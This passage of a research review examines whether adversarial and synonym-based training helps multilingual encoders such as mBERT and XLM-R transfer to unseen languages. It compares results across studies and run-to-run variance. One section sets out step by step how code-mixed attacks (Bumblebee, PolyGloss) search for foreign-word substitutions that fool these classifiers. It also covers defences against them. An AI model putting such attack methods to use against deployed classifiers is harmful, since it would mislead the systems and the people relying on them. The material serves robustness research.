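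Huang and colleagues explain the trend by the shift *δ* between an English sentence and its translation. They expect the shift to be larger for distant languages, so transfer fails more often and robust training can correct more errors. But a larger shift is also more likely to move the translation outside the robust region. On their account, gains should grow with distance until the shift reaches the edge of that region, then shrink. This could explain why the gain was among the smallest for Swahili, where mBERT was weakest, but the cause could equally be that mBERT was pretrained on little Swahili text.

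Huang and colleagues also conclude from the word-swapping test in the previous section that swaps help distant languages and hurt close ones. Compared with their own rerun of plain mBERT, swaps did help the distant languages, but among the close ones they hurt only Spanish and slightly helped German and French. Even in the distant languages, word swapping helped less than synonyms did.

Gains in single languages also depend heavily on the baseline. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Augmentation Improves Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer*, reran plain mBERT with five seeds and obtained the same averages, 83.4% on PAWS-X and 66.0% on XNLI. But for Korean they measured 76.1%, while Huang and colleagues had measured 74.2% and an older benchmark paper had reported 69.6%. Synonym augmentation reached 78.3% in Korean, so its gain is 2.2, 4.1 or 8.7 points, depending on the baseline. Averages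 over several languages vary less and are more reliable.

### Two sentences in different languages

Because the datasets are translations of one another, Huang and colleagues could also pair sentences from different languages, such as an English premise with an Arabic hypothesis. They tested the same classifiers, trained only on English pairs, on all 49 language combinations in PAWS-X and all 225 in XNLI. The averages below separate pairs in a single language (English included) from pairs in two languages.

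| Training method | PAWS-X, one language | PAWS-X, two languages | XNLI, one language | XNLI, two languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.4 | 69.4 | 66.0 | 53.8 |
| Random perturbation | 85.5 | 75.2 | 66.0 | 55.6 |
| Synonym augmentation | 85.4 | 76.5 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

Plain mBERT loses 12 to 14 points of accuracy when the two sentences in a pair are in different languages, and robust training recovers a good part of this loss. On PAWS-X, synonym augmentation raised accuracy on these mixed pairs by 7.1 points, more than three times its gain on same-language pairs. For English paired with Chinese, accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.6%. On XNLI, random perturbation had no effect on same-language pairs but raised accuracy on mixed pairs by nearly two points.

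Huang and colleagues attribute this to tolerance of badly aligned embeddings. Synonym augmentation may create that tolerance by training the classifier to accept approximate matches between words. When both sentences are in English, a word that occurs in both has nearly the same embedding each time, so the classifier can learn to rely on near-identical vectors. This fails when one sentence contains "cat" and the other contains the French "chat". Augmentation replaces words one at a time, so "beautiful" in one sentence may have to be matched with "pretty" in the other. Random noise would have a similar effect if it shifts the two occurrences of a word differently.

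If this explanation is right, part of the benefit is specific to tasks that compare two sentences. Both tasks in the study do this, as do both tasks in the follow-up work by Wang and colleagues and by Ding and colleagues. Classifying film reviews or news articles, the usual targets of synonym attacks, does not require matching one text against another, so a sentiment classifier may gain less.

Accuracy rose least on the language pairs where the encoder was weakest. On XNLI pairs of English and Swahili, it rose from 41.1% to 41.9%, and on pairs of English and Thai, from 44.6% to 45.5%. Both results are still within 13 points of random guessing.

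Mixed pairs differ from code-mixed text, in which a single sentence contains words from two languages. Huang and colleagues list code-mixed input as future work.

### How many copies are enough

On PAWS-X, accuracy rose markedly as Huang and colleagues increased the number of synonym copies per example to ten, and only slightly after that. On XNLI, three copies were enough, probably because XNLI has about eight times as many training pairs. Ten copies of the PAWS-X pairs make about 494,000 examples, and three copies of the XNLI pairs make about 1.2 million.

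Unless Huang and colleagues shortened the training to compensate, which they don't mention, the classifier with ten copies made about ten times as many weight updates as the plain one. Some of the gain on PAWS-X could then come from longer training on a small dataset. Training plain mBERT for the same number of updates would show whether it does, but they don't report that comparison.

The size of the synonym list seems to matter little. When Ding and colleagues cut their list from 49,975 words to 12,493, the average XNLI accuracy of their method, which builds on synonym augmentation, fell only from 68.4% to 68.1%.

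### Does the shape of the region explain the result?

Synonyms beat random noise on XNLI. Huang and colleagues hypothesize that this is because ideal regions look more like hulls than balls, and synonyms should trace a hull better than random noise would.

The evidence for this is mixed. On PAWS-X the two methods tie, with noise ahead in Spanish, French and Chinese and synonyms ahead in German, Japanese and Korean. If shape were decisive, it should have mattered there too. The two methods also differ in more than shape:

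- Synonym augmentation changes the text that enters the encoder, so every layer has to process the altered sentence. Random perturbation changes only the encoder's output.
- Synonym augmentation draws on outside knowledge, a list of English words with similar meanings, while random noise uses none.
- The four radii that Huang and colleagues tried for the ball were a factor of ten apart. A radius between two of them, or one that suits Thai better than English, might have done better.

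Two follow-up studies test parts of the idea. In one, Wang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2021 study, built a method called SALT that needs no synonym list. Before fine-tuning, mBERT predicts substitutes for the word at each position in the training sentences. SALT keeps only predictions above a set probability and can limit them to one language. During training, it also averages the embeddings of the original word and its substitute, with a separate random weight for each dimension, which gives a random point in the box that has the two embeddings at opposite corners.

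With only English substitutes, SALT raised mBERT's average accuracy on the six unseen languages of PAWS-X from 81.6% to 83.4%. Adding French, German and Spanish substitutes raised it to 84.1%. English substitutes alone therefore produced most of the gain, which is the closest thing to a confirmation of the 2021 result by a different method. When Wang and colleagues turned off the mixing, accuracy fell to 83.3%, which suggests that training on the points between words helps, as it did for DNE under attack.

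On XNLI, SALT scored one point higher than plain mBERT in the unseen languages, a smaller gain than the synonym list gave. Wang and colleagues count the list as external data and treat its score as an upper bound. But the list covers only English, so a developer without resources in the target languages could use it.

Ding and colleagues think that synonym augmentation covers too small a region of mBERT's embedding space, because English synonyms lie among other English words and far from the clusters that other languages form. Their method trains the classifier on both the original and the altered sentence and adds two terms to the loss. The first rewards a larger distance between the two sentences' average embeddings, so that the classifier must give the right answer at points further apart. The second keeps the attention patterns, which record how strongly each word draws on every other,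 similar in both sentences to preserve the meaning. mBERT's average accuracy across languages, including English, was 68.4% on XNLI and 86.2% on PAWS-X, compared with the 67.6% and 85.4% that Huang and colleagues reported. This fits the earlier finding that wide regions protect better against synonym attacks. However, Ding and colleagues copied the rival methods' mBERT scores from the 2021 paper, so some of the 0.8-point gain on each dataset may come from differences in training.

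Neither study measured a robust region, and the gains in other languages may not depend on one. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on one language can make an encoder lose some of what it learned about others. Synonym augmentation may reduce this loss by keeping the classifier from adapting too closely to particular English words. That would also explain the XNLI results, where accuracy fell in English and rose in every other language tested.

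Results on alignment don't decide between the two explanations. *Measuring Cross-Lingual Transferability of Multilingual Transformers on Sentence Classification* (Chi, Huang and Mao, 2023) uses XLM-R to test whether the similarity of translated sentences predicts how well a classifier transfers. For each source language, it ranks the other 14 by the similarity of their sentence vectors and by accuracy on XNLI. Cosine similarity put 65.0% of the language pairs in the right order on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and the paper concludes that better alignment doesn't guarantee better transfer. When English was the source, the figure was 78.0%, so similarity is a reasonable but incomplete guide to transfer from English.

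### Other encoders

Ding and colleagues ran the only direct replication on another encoder, fine-tuning XLM-R base on the same synonym copies made by Huang and colleagues. On XNLI, average accuracy over the 14 unseen languages rose from 74.1% to 74.7%. On PAWS-X, the average gain over the six unseen languages was also about 0.6 points. These gains are between a quarter and a third of those on mBERT, and Ding and colleagues don't report the spread between runs, so chance could account for a good part of them.

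With XLM-R, the link between a language's distance from English and its gain in accuracy also nearly disappeared, with the rank correlation on XNLI falling to about 0.13. Hindi gained 2.0 points and Swahili 1.5, but Turkish and Bulgarian lost accuracy. XLM-R may already handle most of the cases that augmentation repaired in mBERT. The encoder matters far more than the training method, since plain XLM-R beats plain mBERT by more than nine points in XNLI's unseen languages.

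Several other studies trained XLM-R with noise in its embeddings instead of synonyms, and most also found small gains:

| Study | Encoder | Method | XNLI accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (2020) | XLM-R large | Random noise (two versions) | 80.9 to 81.2 and 81.4 |
| Pereira, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding* | XLM-R large | Adversarial training towards a chosen wrong label | 80.9 to 81.7 |
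| Chi and colleagues | XLM-R base | Random noise | 65.7 to 66.1 |

The first two rows include English and the third doesn't. Pereira and colleagues pick a wrong label, with probability proportional to how often the classifier currently makes that mistake, and then shift the embeddings towards it. Thai gained 1.6 points, Hindi 1.5 and Turkish 1.4, while German gained nothing, so the pattern of larger gains in distant languages does appear on XLM-R with this method.

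Chi and colleagues also isolated the effect of changing the language by comparing a classifier's errors on its English training examples with its errors on human translations of the same examples. After translation, the error rate of XLM-R on XNLI rose by 21.1 points with ordinary fine-tuning and by 19.5 points with noise in training. Noise therefore reduced the accuracy lost to translation, and didn't only make the classifier better at the task in general.

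Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2021) report a larger gain in *Consistency Regularization for Cross-Lingual Fine-Tuning* from adding a loss term that penalises differences between the classifier's predictions for an example and an altered copy. The alterations include random noise, different ways of splitting words into pieces, and words swapped for translations from bilingual dictionaries. The accuracy of XLM-R base rose from 74.9% to 77.7% on XNLI and from 84.9% to 87.5% on PAWS-X. But they chose their settings by accuracy on labelled development data in all the languages, which a developer without such labels couldn't do. The dictionaries also supply information about the target languages that English synonyms don't.

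As of October 2026, there appears to be no published replication of the synonym experiment on an encoder newer than XLM-R or on a classifier built from a large language model, though one may exist outside the preprint literature. The gain was much smaller with XLM-R than with mBERT, so the mBERT figures are a poor guide to how much a current model would benefit.

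## Is worst-case or average-case noise the better preparation for a new language?

The published results conflict, and neither kind of noise is clearly better. Huang and colleagues found random noise better than adversarial training on PAWS-X and no different on XNLI. Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Adversarial Training in Self-Learning for Cross-Lingual Text Classification*, had found adversarial training far better on news articles. (Xin Dong, the first author, is not the Dong who worked on convex hulls.) Most of the gains in the 2020 study are no larger than the differences between repeated runs of the same classifier.

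Huang and colleagues explain their result by noting that translation isn't designed to fool the classifier, so training for average shifts should prepare the classifier better than training for the worst ones. But translation isn't random noise either. If languages form separate clusters in mBERT's embedding space, as Ding and colleagues think, moving from English to French shifts many words in a similar direction. Random noise gives the classifier little practice with such a consistent shift, whereas adversarial training flattens the loss in every direction. Either kind of noise could therefore be the better preparation.

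### Topic labels learned from 1,000 English articles

Dong and colleagues used MLDoc, a collection of Reuters news articles in eight languages, with each article labeled corporate, economics, government or market. They fine-tuned mBERT on 1,000 English articles and tested it on 4,000 articles in each other language. At each update, the adversarial version shifts the embeddings by one gradient step under the L2 norm, and the random version adds noise to them. The figures are accuracy in percent.

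| Test language | Ordinary | Random noise | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 75.0 | 79.3 | 82.2 |
| Chinese | 71.3 | 73.8 | 82.0 |
| Spanish | 78.3 | 73.0 | 81.5 |
| French | 77.8 | 81.3 | 83.7 |
| Italian | 68.5 | 67.1 | 72.9 |
| Japanese | 71.8 | 73.1 | 75.6 |
| Russian | 76.6 | 66.9 | 78.8 |
| Average | 74.2 | 73.5 | 79.5 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy in all seven languages. Random noise raised it in four and lowered it in three, by nearly ten points in Russian.

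Dong and colleagues then added self-learning, which uses unlabelled text in the target language. The English-trained classifier labels 1,000 articles in that language, and the researchers add the 50 it is most confident about in each topic to the training set. They retrain the classifier with the same adversarial shifts and repeat the cycle until validation accuracy stops improving.

An earlier self-learning method from the same group, without noise, averaged 82.7% over the seven languages. Self-learning reached 83.5% with random noise and 85.6% with adversarial training. So unlabelled text in the target language raised accuracy by more than adversarial training did on its own, and adversarial training added about three points to self-learning. mBERT trained on labelled articles in each language averaged 90.8%.

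The second task was to sort requests to a digital assistant into 12 intents, such as setting an alarm or asking about the weather. The classifier was trained on about 43,000 English requests. Adversarial training raised accuracy from 82.4% to 87.9% in Spanish and from 62.8% to 67.2% in Thai. Adversarial training combined with self-learning reached 92.4% in Spanish and 76.0% in Thai, compared with 88.3% and 71.5% for self-learning alone. Dong and colleagues didn't test random noise on this task, so these results show that adversarial training helps but not that it beats average-case noise.

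### English articles with foreign words

Dong and colleagues also tested the English-trained classifiers on English articles in which they had translated every word they could with a bilingual dictionary. The dictionaries covered from 32% of the running words for Chinese to 52% for German and Spanish. The articles kept English word order, so the test isolates the effect of foreign vocabulary.

| Training method | Original English (%) | With translated words, average of 7 languages (%) | Loss (points) |
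|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0 | 86.0 | 7.0 |
| Random noise | 92.4 | 87.4 | 5.0 |
| Adversarial | 94.4 | 90.1 | 4.3 |

Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that adversarial training copes much better with foreign words. It has the highest accuracy, but it already led random noise by two points on the unaltered articles. The two methods differ by only 0.7 points in how much accuracy they lose to the foreign words, and both lose less than ordinary training.

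The dictionary substitutions were made without regard to their effect on the classifier, so the test measures accuracy, not resistance to attack. It is also easier than real transfer. Plain mBERT scored 86.0% on the mixed articles but only 74.2% on real foreign ones, which differ from English articles in word order and the news they cover as well as vocabulary.

### Why the two studies might disagree

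In the 2020 tasks the classifier labels a single text, while in PAWS-X and XNLI it compares two sentences. Random noise may help on sentence pairs because it stops the classifier from relying on identical vectors for a word that appears in both. A topic classifier doesn't rely on such matches, which would explain why random noise did not improve the average on MLDoc, but not why adversarial training helped so much there.

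The size of the training set is another possible explanation. With 1,000 articles, batches of 64 and five passes through the data, the topic classifier makes only about 80 weight updates before any self-learning, whereas XNLI has nearly 400,000 training pairs. A classifier that has learned from so little data may gain more from any method that discourages reliance on accidental details. But a small training set is at most part of the explanation, because the intent classifier trained on about as many English examples as PAWS-X provides, and adversarial training still added about five points, compared with 0.7 on PAWS-X.

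The perturbations differ in where they act and how large they are. Dong and colleagues (2020) shift the vectors that enter the encoder, so every layer processes the change, while Huang and colleagues (2021) shift the vectors that come out of it. The 2020 study used a radius of 1.0 under the L2 norm. If that limit applies to the whole text, as the formula suggests, it covers 96 positions of 768 numbers each, and spreading the shift evenly would move each number by about 0.004. The 2021 study allowed each number to move by 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1, so the 2020 shift would fall between the two smallest options. The comparison is loose because the encoder's input and output may differ in scale.

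The two studies probably differ most in how they chose their settings. Huang and colleagues used only English validation data. Dong and colleagues tuned on the validation set of each target language, and their radius for Japanese is 10 instead of 1. A developer without labelled Japanese text couldn't have found that value. MLDoc's validation sets hold 1,000 labelled articles per language, as many as the English training set, so a developer who had them could train on them instead.

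Keung, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Use English Dev*, compared pairs of mBERT training checkpoints and counted how often English validation accuracy moved in the same direction as test accuracy in the target language. On MLDoc the two agreed between 42% (Japanese) and 59% (Spanish) of the time, so choosing a checkpoint by English accuracy was little better than chance. On XNLI, agreement ranged from 35% in Turkish to 88% in French. Validation accuracy in the target language agreed with test accuracy more than 90% of the time on MLDoc.

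Using target-language labels to choose a model can raise the reported score without any change to the training method. The best of ten mBERT runs scored 55.3% on Thai XNLI when Keung and colleagues picked each run's snapshot by English accuracy, and 57.3% when they picked it by Thai accuracy. In *One For All & All For One*, Schmidt, Vulić and Glavaš (2023) trained XLM-R large with 21 combinations of settings and three random seeds each. With ten models to choose from, they got 77.6% on sentence-pair inference across 25 languages when they selected on English, and 78.4% when they selected on the target languages. For recognising names in text, the score was 39.9 with selection on English and 49.9 with selection on the target languages.

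In the 2020 comparison, the tuning could favour adversarial training because it has a radius to adjust and ordinary training doesn't. The published settings don't show whether random noise was tuned as carefully. In the 2021 comparison, the bias could run the other way. If English validation accuracy favoured a very small radius, adversarial training would have had almost no effect, and its average on XNLI did match that of ordinary training.

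### How much accuracy varies between runs

Two runs of the same method differ in their random seed, which sets the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. When Keung and colleagues trained mBERT ten times on MLDoc, English validation accuracy stayed within 0.9 points, but accuracy in other languages varied far more. The table compares the gap between the best and worst of these ten runs with the changes that Dong and colleagues report.

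| Language | Best minus worst of ten ordinary runs (points) | Change with random noise (points) | Change with adversarial training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 5.9 | +4.3 | +7.2 |
| Chinese | 7.6 | +2.5 | +10.7 |
| Spanish | 4.6 | −5.3 | +3.2 |
| French | 15.0 | +3.5 | +5.9 |
| Italian | 6.0 | −1.4 | +4.4 |
| Japanese | 7.1 | +1.3 | +3.8 |
| Russian | 7.2 | −9.7 | +2.2 |

Only the adversarial gains in German and Chinese exceed the gap between the best and worst runs. Dong and colleagues report no repeated runs, so each of their figures may come from a single run. Even the German gain is doubtful, because Keung and colleagues list a published score of 82.4% for plain mBERT, slightly above the 82.2% that adversarial training reached. For Chinese, Dong's group had reported 75.4% for plain mBERT a year earlier, which would cut the gain from 10.7 points to 6.6. For Russian, the earlier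 baseline was 70.7% rather than 76.6%, which would raise the gain from 2.2 points to 8.1.

The average gain of 5.3 points is harder to dismiss, since all seven languages improved. A rough calculation from the ranges above gives that average a standard deviation of 1.4 points if each language varies independently, in which case the gain is almost certainly real. If a run that does badly in one language does badly in all, the standard deviation is 3.5 points and the gain could well be luck. The comparison is also imperfect because Keung and colleagues trained on 10,000 articles, and a classifier trained on 1,000 may vary more. The ten-point fall in Russian with random noise suggests that it does, since noise of that size should barely change the classifier.

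Wu, Van Durme and Dredze (2022), in *Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer is Under-specified Optimization*, offer an explanation for this variation. They fine-tuned one copy of an encoder on English alone and another on English plus a second language, starting from identical weights. Then they mixed the two sets of weights in varying proportions:

*θ*(*α*) = *α* *θ*(both languages) + (1 − *α*) *θ*(English only).

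As *α* rose from 0 to 1, English accuracy stayed the same while accuracy in the other language rose steadily. Many sets of weights therefore perform equally well in English but very differently in another language. Training on English data alone gives no basis for choosing between them, so which set a run reaches is partly luck. The pattern held on four tasks with both mBERT and XLM-R, though accuracy in the other language changed less with XLM-R. Worst-case and average-case noise both add constraints that narrow the choice of weights, and experiments are needed to show which constraint favours weights that work in other languages.

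The 2021 results are more reliable because each is an average of ten runs, which varies only about a third as much as a single run. On XNLI, Keung and colleagues found that the best and worst runs differed by 1.6 points in Turkish and up to 4.3 in Thai. Synonym augmentation's gains of two to three points in Hindi, Urdu, Thai, Turkish and Chinese are much larger than chance would produce in a ten-run average. The loss of about 2.5 points in Thai with both adversarial training and random noise is too. On PAWS-X, the smaller gains from adversarial training were statistically significant in German, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Random noise beat adversarial training by an average of 1.6 points on the unseen languages. This difference is probably real, though Huang and colleagues tested each method for significance only against ordinary training.

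A significance test on a single run can mislead here. Keung and colleagues point out that the usual test accounts only for the choice of test examples, so a difference of 2.5 points would pass it on the MLDoc and XNLI test sets. Ten identical training runs differed by more than that in all seven MLDoc languages and in half of the XNLI languages.

In *Do Explicit Alignments Robustly Improve Multilingual Encoders?*, Wu and Dredze (2020) found that the standard deviation of XLM-R's average XNLI accuracy over five seeds was 0.5 points for the base model and 0.6 for the large one. They tested methods that use parallel sentences to pull translations together in the embedding space, and gains that others had reported from single runs disappeared when Wu and Dredze repeated the experiments. The 0.6 points that English synonyms added to XLM-R base are about one standard deviation, so they may also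 be due to chance.

Averaging the weights of several snapshots or runs reduces chance variation in the results without needing any labels in the target language. In the experiments with 63 runs, Schmidt and colleagues reached 78.3% on sentence-pair inference by averaging ten runs, almost the same as by selecting on target-language labels. Schmidt, Vulić and Glavaš (2023), in *Free Lunch*, found that averaging the snapshots of a single run also improves accuracy and often lowers its variance. Neither comparison of adversarial and random noise averaged weights.

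### Penalising inconsistent answers

Consistency training, the approach of Zheng and colleagues, adds a penalty when the classifier's predictions for an example and its altered copy differ. *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* adds random noise to the embeddings and minimises

loss on the original + *λ* [ KL(*p* ‖ *q*) + KL(*q* ‖ *p*) ],

where *p* and *q* are the label probabilities for the original and the noisy input, *λ* sets the weight of the penalty, and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. An earlier method, SMART, uses the same penalty but searches for the worst shift. On English tasks, random noise matched or beat SMART and FreeLB, at the cost of about four passes through the network per update instead of at least six. That is the closest available comparison of worst-case and average-case noise within consistency training, but it covers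 only English. The paper's XNLI results have no adversarial version, and the gains there (0.3 and 0.5 points with XLM-R large, over five runs) are smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

Zheng and colleagues separated the effect of the noise from that of the consistency penalty in their method, xTune. They trained XLM-R base on XNLI with each kind of altered copy, first as ordinary extra training data and then with the penalty. Plain XLM-R averaged 74.9% accuracy and scored 10.6 points higher in English than in the other languages.

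| Altered copies | As extra data (%) | With the penalty (%) | English lead with the penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the embeddings | 74.7 | 76.3 | 10.5 |
| Words split into different pieces | 75.3 | 76.5 | 10.2 |
| Words swapped for dictionary translations | 76.5 | 77.6 | 9.1 |
| Machine translations of the whole text | 78.8 | 79.7 | 6.9 |

Random noise did not help as extra training data, and it added 1.4 points of accuracy when used with the penalty. This gain is probably real, since the figures average five seeds and it is nearly three times the standard deviation between runs. But accuracy rose almost as much in English as in other languages, so the noise improved the classifier in general and hardly narrowed the gap between languages. Only the copies that contained words from other languages narrowed it substantially.

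Tuning on labels in every language inflates these gains, but they don't depend entirely on a dictionary for each language. Zheng and colleagues had no dictionary for Swahili or Urdu, yet accuracy with XLM-R large rose by 2.2 points in Swahili and 5.4 in Urdu. Published scores for plain XLM-R large differ by up to 2.7 points in Swahili and 2.1 in Urdu, so only the Urdu gain clearly exceeds that variation.

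## Does resistance to attack carry over to unseen languages?

Resistance to attack seems to carry over to unseen languages to some extent, but the evidence is indirect. Classifiers trained on sentences that mix many languages become harder to fool with words from languages outside the mix. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published the more direct experiment of hardening a classifier with English synonyms alone and then attacking it on French or Swahili text.

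### What a fair test requires

Testing whether resistance transfers requires two copies of the same classifier, one trained normally on English and the other trained robustly on the same data. The tester attacks both copies on sentences in an unseen language, running a new search for adversarial examples against each, and compares the attacks' success rates.

Unless the robust classifier is compared with a normally trained copy, a low attack success rate may only reflect a good encoder. Reusing old adversarial examples instead of searching for new ones makes the robust classifier look stronger than it is, as Yoo and Qi found in English. Clean accuracy in the unseen language also matters, because no attack can succeed against a classifier that gives every text the same label.

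### Why accuracy can carry over without resistance

Suppose the robust region around an English sentence extends a distance *r* in every direction. The French translation lies at distance *d*, and swapping in a French synonym shifts it by a further distance *s*. The classifier certainly labels the translation like the original if *d* < *r*. It certainly withstands the French swap only if

*d* + *s* < *r*,

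because the two shifts may point the same way. Training that makes the region just large enough to reach the French sentence therefore guarantees nothing against a French attacker.

The small classifier from the earlier sections can illustrate this. The English sentence is at (0.6, 0.4), and a score above zero gives the correct label. Suppose the French translation is at (0.4, 0.6) and replacing a word with a French synonym moves it to (0.3, 0.7). The table shows the scores before and after one training update.

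| Training | Weights | English | French | French after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further update | (2, −1) | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Update on the clean English input | (2.09, −0.94) | 0.88 | 0.27 | −0.03 |
| Update on the attacked English input | (2.08, −0.82) | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

All three versions label the French sentence correctly, but only the adversarially trained one still does after the synonym swap. It was trained against a shift of size 0.3, exactly enough to cover the shifts from the translation (0.2) and the synonym (0.1) combined.

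Resistance carries over in the small example because the same two weights apply to every input. A deep network, however, can resist small changes to English sentences but still be sensitive to them in French. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that training made image classifiers less sensitive mainly around the training images. The small example therefore shows only that resistance can transfer.

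### Attacks that mix languages

A synonym attack in an unseen language needs a synonym list for that language. Tan and Joty (2021), in *Code-Mixing on Sesame Street*, avoided needing one by replacing some of the words in English sentences with translations. This produces code-mixed text, which many multilingual people use in conversation and on social media.

Their stronger attack, Bumblebee, works on the sentence pairs of XNLI:

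1. It takes translations of both sentences into the other languages. XNLI already contains these for 14 languages.
2. A word aligner, a program that matches words in a sentence with words in its translation, finds the foreign counterpart of each English phrase.
3. The attack goes through the sentences, tries the available counterparts and keeps the version that raises the classifier's loss most.
4. It skips a replacement if the previous word comes from the same foreign language and the phrase would then have the wrong word order.

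Like TextFooler, Bumblebee needs the model's output but no access to its internals. The table gives accuracy on XNLI, in percent, for classifiers trained only on English. The clean figures are averages over all 15 languages. Random mixing uses the same candidate phrases as Bumblebee, but without a search.

| Encoder | Clean | Random mixing | Bumblebee |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | 79.85 | 75.04 | 8.18 |
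| XLM-R base | 74.06 | 65.19 | 3.53 |
| mBERT | 65.66 | 59.17 | 4.45 |

The attack succeeds 89.75% of the time against XLM-R large. Random mixing lowers the same model's score by less than five points, so the encoder can handle foreign words in an English sentence reasonably well. As with English synonyms, most of the damage comes from searching for the replacements that fool the model.

The figures in the last column describe an extreme attacker who can draw on 14 languages within one sentence. Few people could follow the resulting sentences, so it is hard to say that they preserve the original meaning. Tan and Joty also tested a more realistic attack limited to one foreign language, but XLM-R base still did very poorly, with an accuracy of 56% when the attack used Turkish, 49% with French, 39% with Swahili and 36% with Vietnamese.

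Adding languages also strengthens the attack far more than widening the search does. With Swahili alone, Bumblebee succeeded 48.5% of the time. Keeping three partial solutions at each step instead of one raised this to only 49.7%, while adding French and Spanish raised it to 75.7%.

Tan and Joty observe that XLM-R is more resistant to attacks in a foreign language if it was pretrained on more text in that language. The link is moderate, with a rank correlation of about 0.47 between accuracy under attack and the amount of pretraining text across the 19 languages they tested singly. Afrikaans did well with only 1.3 gigabytes of text, while Vietnamese did worst despite having 137. But the other four of the five weakest languages were Swahili, Filipino, Albanian and Urdu, and languages like these tend to lack labelled data as well as pretraining text.

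The writing system also matters. People who mix Hindi into English often write the Hindi words in Latin letters. When Tan and Joty converted the Hindi candidates to Latin letters, XLM-R large's accuracy under attack fell from 61.4% to 42.0%.

No automatic attack of this type, including Bumblebee, can guarantee that a replacement keeps the meaning. For example, the aligner often matched the English word "the" with a Chinese possessive particle. Tan and Joty's other attack, PolyGloss, takes single words from bilingual dictionaries and keeps only those that also appear in a translation of the whole sentence, which removes most wrong senses of ambiguous words. This filter raised XLM-R large's accuracy under attack from 6.1% to 28.3% when PolyGloss could draw on the 13 XNLI languages with suitable dictionaries.

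This could mean that words translated in the wrong sense had caused much of the accuracy loss, or only that the filter left the attacker with fewer words to choose from. Tan and Joty then kept the filter and increased the number of languages to 31, and accuracy fell to 8.8%. The attack therefore works without mistranslated words if it has enough candidates.

### Training on mixed sentences

Tan and Joty then trained XLM-R base to resist such attacks. They call their method code-mixed adversarial training (CAT), but it never searches for the worst change during training. It is closer to synonym augmentation with translations in place of synonyms:

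1. They run Bumblebee against the normally trained classifier and count how often each language contributes to a successful attack. If language *i* contributes *l*ᵢ times, its share is *f*ᵢ = *l*ᵢ / (sum of all *l*ⱼ).
2. For each English training example, they draw two languages at random according to these shares, translate the example into both and align the translations with the original.
3. They replace each phrase, with a probability of 0.5, by its counterpart in one of the two languages.
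4. They make nine such copies of each example and train for one pass on the originals and copies together.

The normally trained classifier made ten passes through the English data, so both classifiers received about 60,000 weight updates. A difference between them therefore can't be due to the number of updates, whereas longer training may explain the augmented classifier's synonym results on PAWS-X.

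A third classifier in the comparison trained on the English examples and on complete translations into the same randomly drawn languages, without any mixing. The training mix includes Swahili, Hindi and Urdu but not Filipino or Indonesian. The figures are accuracy in percent.

| Test | English only | Full translations | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text, average of 15 languages | 74.1 | 77.3 | 77.1 |
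| Clean pairs in two different languages | 66.1 | 72.0 | 75.5 |
| New attack with all 14 XNLI languages | 3.5 | 7.0 | 12.6 |
| New attack with Swahili | 38.5 | 50.5 | 58.6 |
| New attack with Hindi and Urdu | 29.1 | 40.6 | 48.2 |
| New attack with Filipino | 37.0 | 44.4 | 49.1 |
| New attack with Indonesian and Filipino | 24.8 | 33.2 | 38.2 |

CAT raised accuracy under the Filipino attack by 12.2 points, although no Filipino word appeared in its training data. Clean accuracy rose by only three points, so better accuracy alone can't explain this. Dividing by the average clean accuracy gives a rough attack success rate of 50% against the English-only classifier and 36% against CAT. (The attack starts from English sentences, so the exact rates would require clean accuracy in English.)

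Swahili is a convenient comparison because the English-only classifier has nearly the same accuracy under attack there, 38.5% against 37.0%. Including Swahili words in training raised that accuracy by 20.0 points. About three-fifths of the gain therefore remained when the attacker's language was missing from training.

Much of that remaining benefit comes from the additional languages rather than the mixing. Training on complete translations raised accuracy under the Filipino attack by 7.4 points, and CAT added another 4.8. For Indonesian and Filipino together, the gains were 8.4 and 4.9 points. These results don't show what English synonym swaps would achieve for a developer with only English data, because both successful methods translated the training data into 14 languages.

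The attack also remained strong when it could use every XNLI language. CAT correctly classified 50.2% of the adversarial sentences written against the English-only classifier, but only 12.6% after a new attack on CAT itself.

CAT's most striking gain in clean accuracy was on pairs whose two sentences are in different languages. The English-only classifier lost 8.0 points on these pairs relative to pairs in one language, and CAT lost 1.6. Tan and Joty attribute the smaller loss to CAT relying less on words that appear in both sentences. The result supports the earlier explanation of why English synonyms helped on mixed pairs. Relying less on shared words may also account for part of CAT's resistance to attacks using Filipino, but it wouldn't help a classifier that reads single texts.

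The setting also differs from a real attack on Filipino text because every test sentence started in English and mostly kept English word order. Accuracy on sentences written entirely in Filipino and attacked with Filipino synonyms could be higher or lower. XLM-R's pretraining data also included both left-out languages, with 148 gigabytes of Indonesian text and 3 of Filipino.

### Requests to a digital assistant

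Training on labelled data in more languages can also make models more resistant to attack, without any special defence. Birshert and Artemova (2021), in *Call Larisa Ivanovna*, studied models that read requests to a digital assistant, mostly about air travel. Each model classifies the request by intent, such as finding a flight, and marks details such as the departure city. The data contains the same requests in English, German, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese.

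They fine-tuned mBERT and XLM-R once on English alone and once on all seven languages. Their two attacks go through a sentence in random order and replace a word with its translation whenever that raises the loss. The word-level version translates each word on its own, and the phrase-level version takes the matching words from a translation of the whole sentence. Each attack uses one foreign language at a time. The success rates below are calculated from their average accuracies.

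| Measure | Trained on | Clean (%) | After word-level attack (%) | Success rate (%) | After phrase-level attack (%) | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent correct | Seven languages | 98 | 88 | 10 | 95 | 3 |
| Intent correct | English only | 92 | 77 | 16 | 80 | 13 |
| Intent and all details correct | Seven languages | 83 | 14 | 83 | 35 | 58 |
| Intent and all details correct | English only | 60 | 5 | 92 | 10 | 83 |

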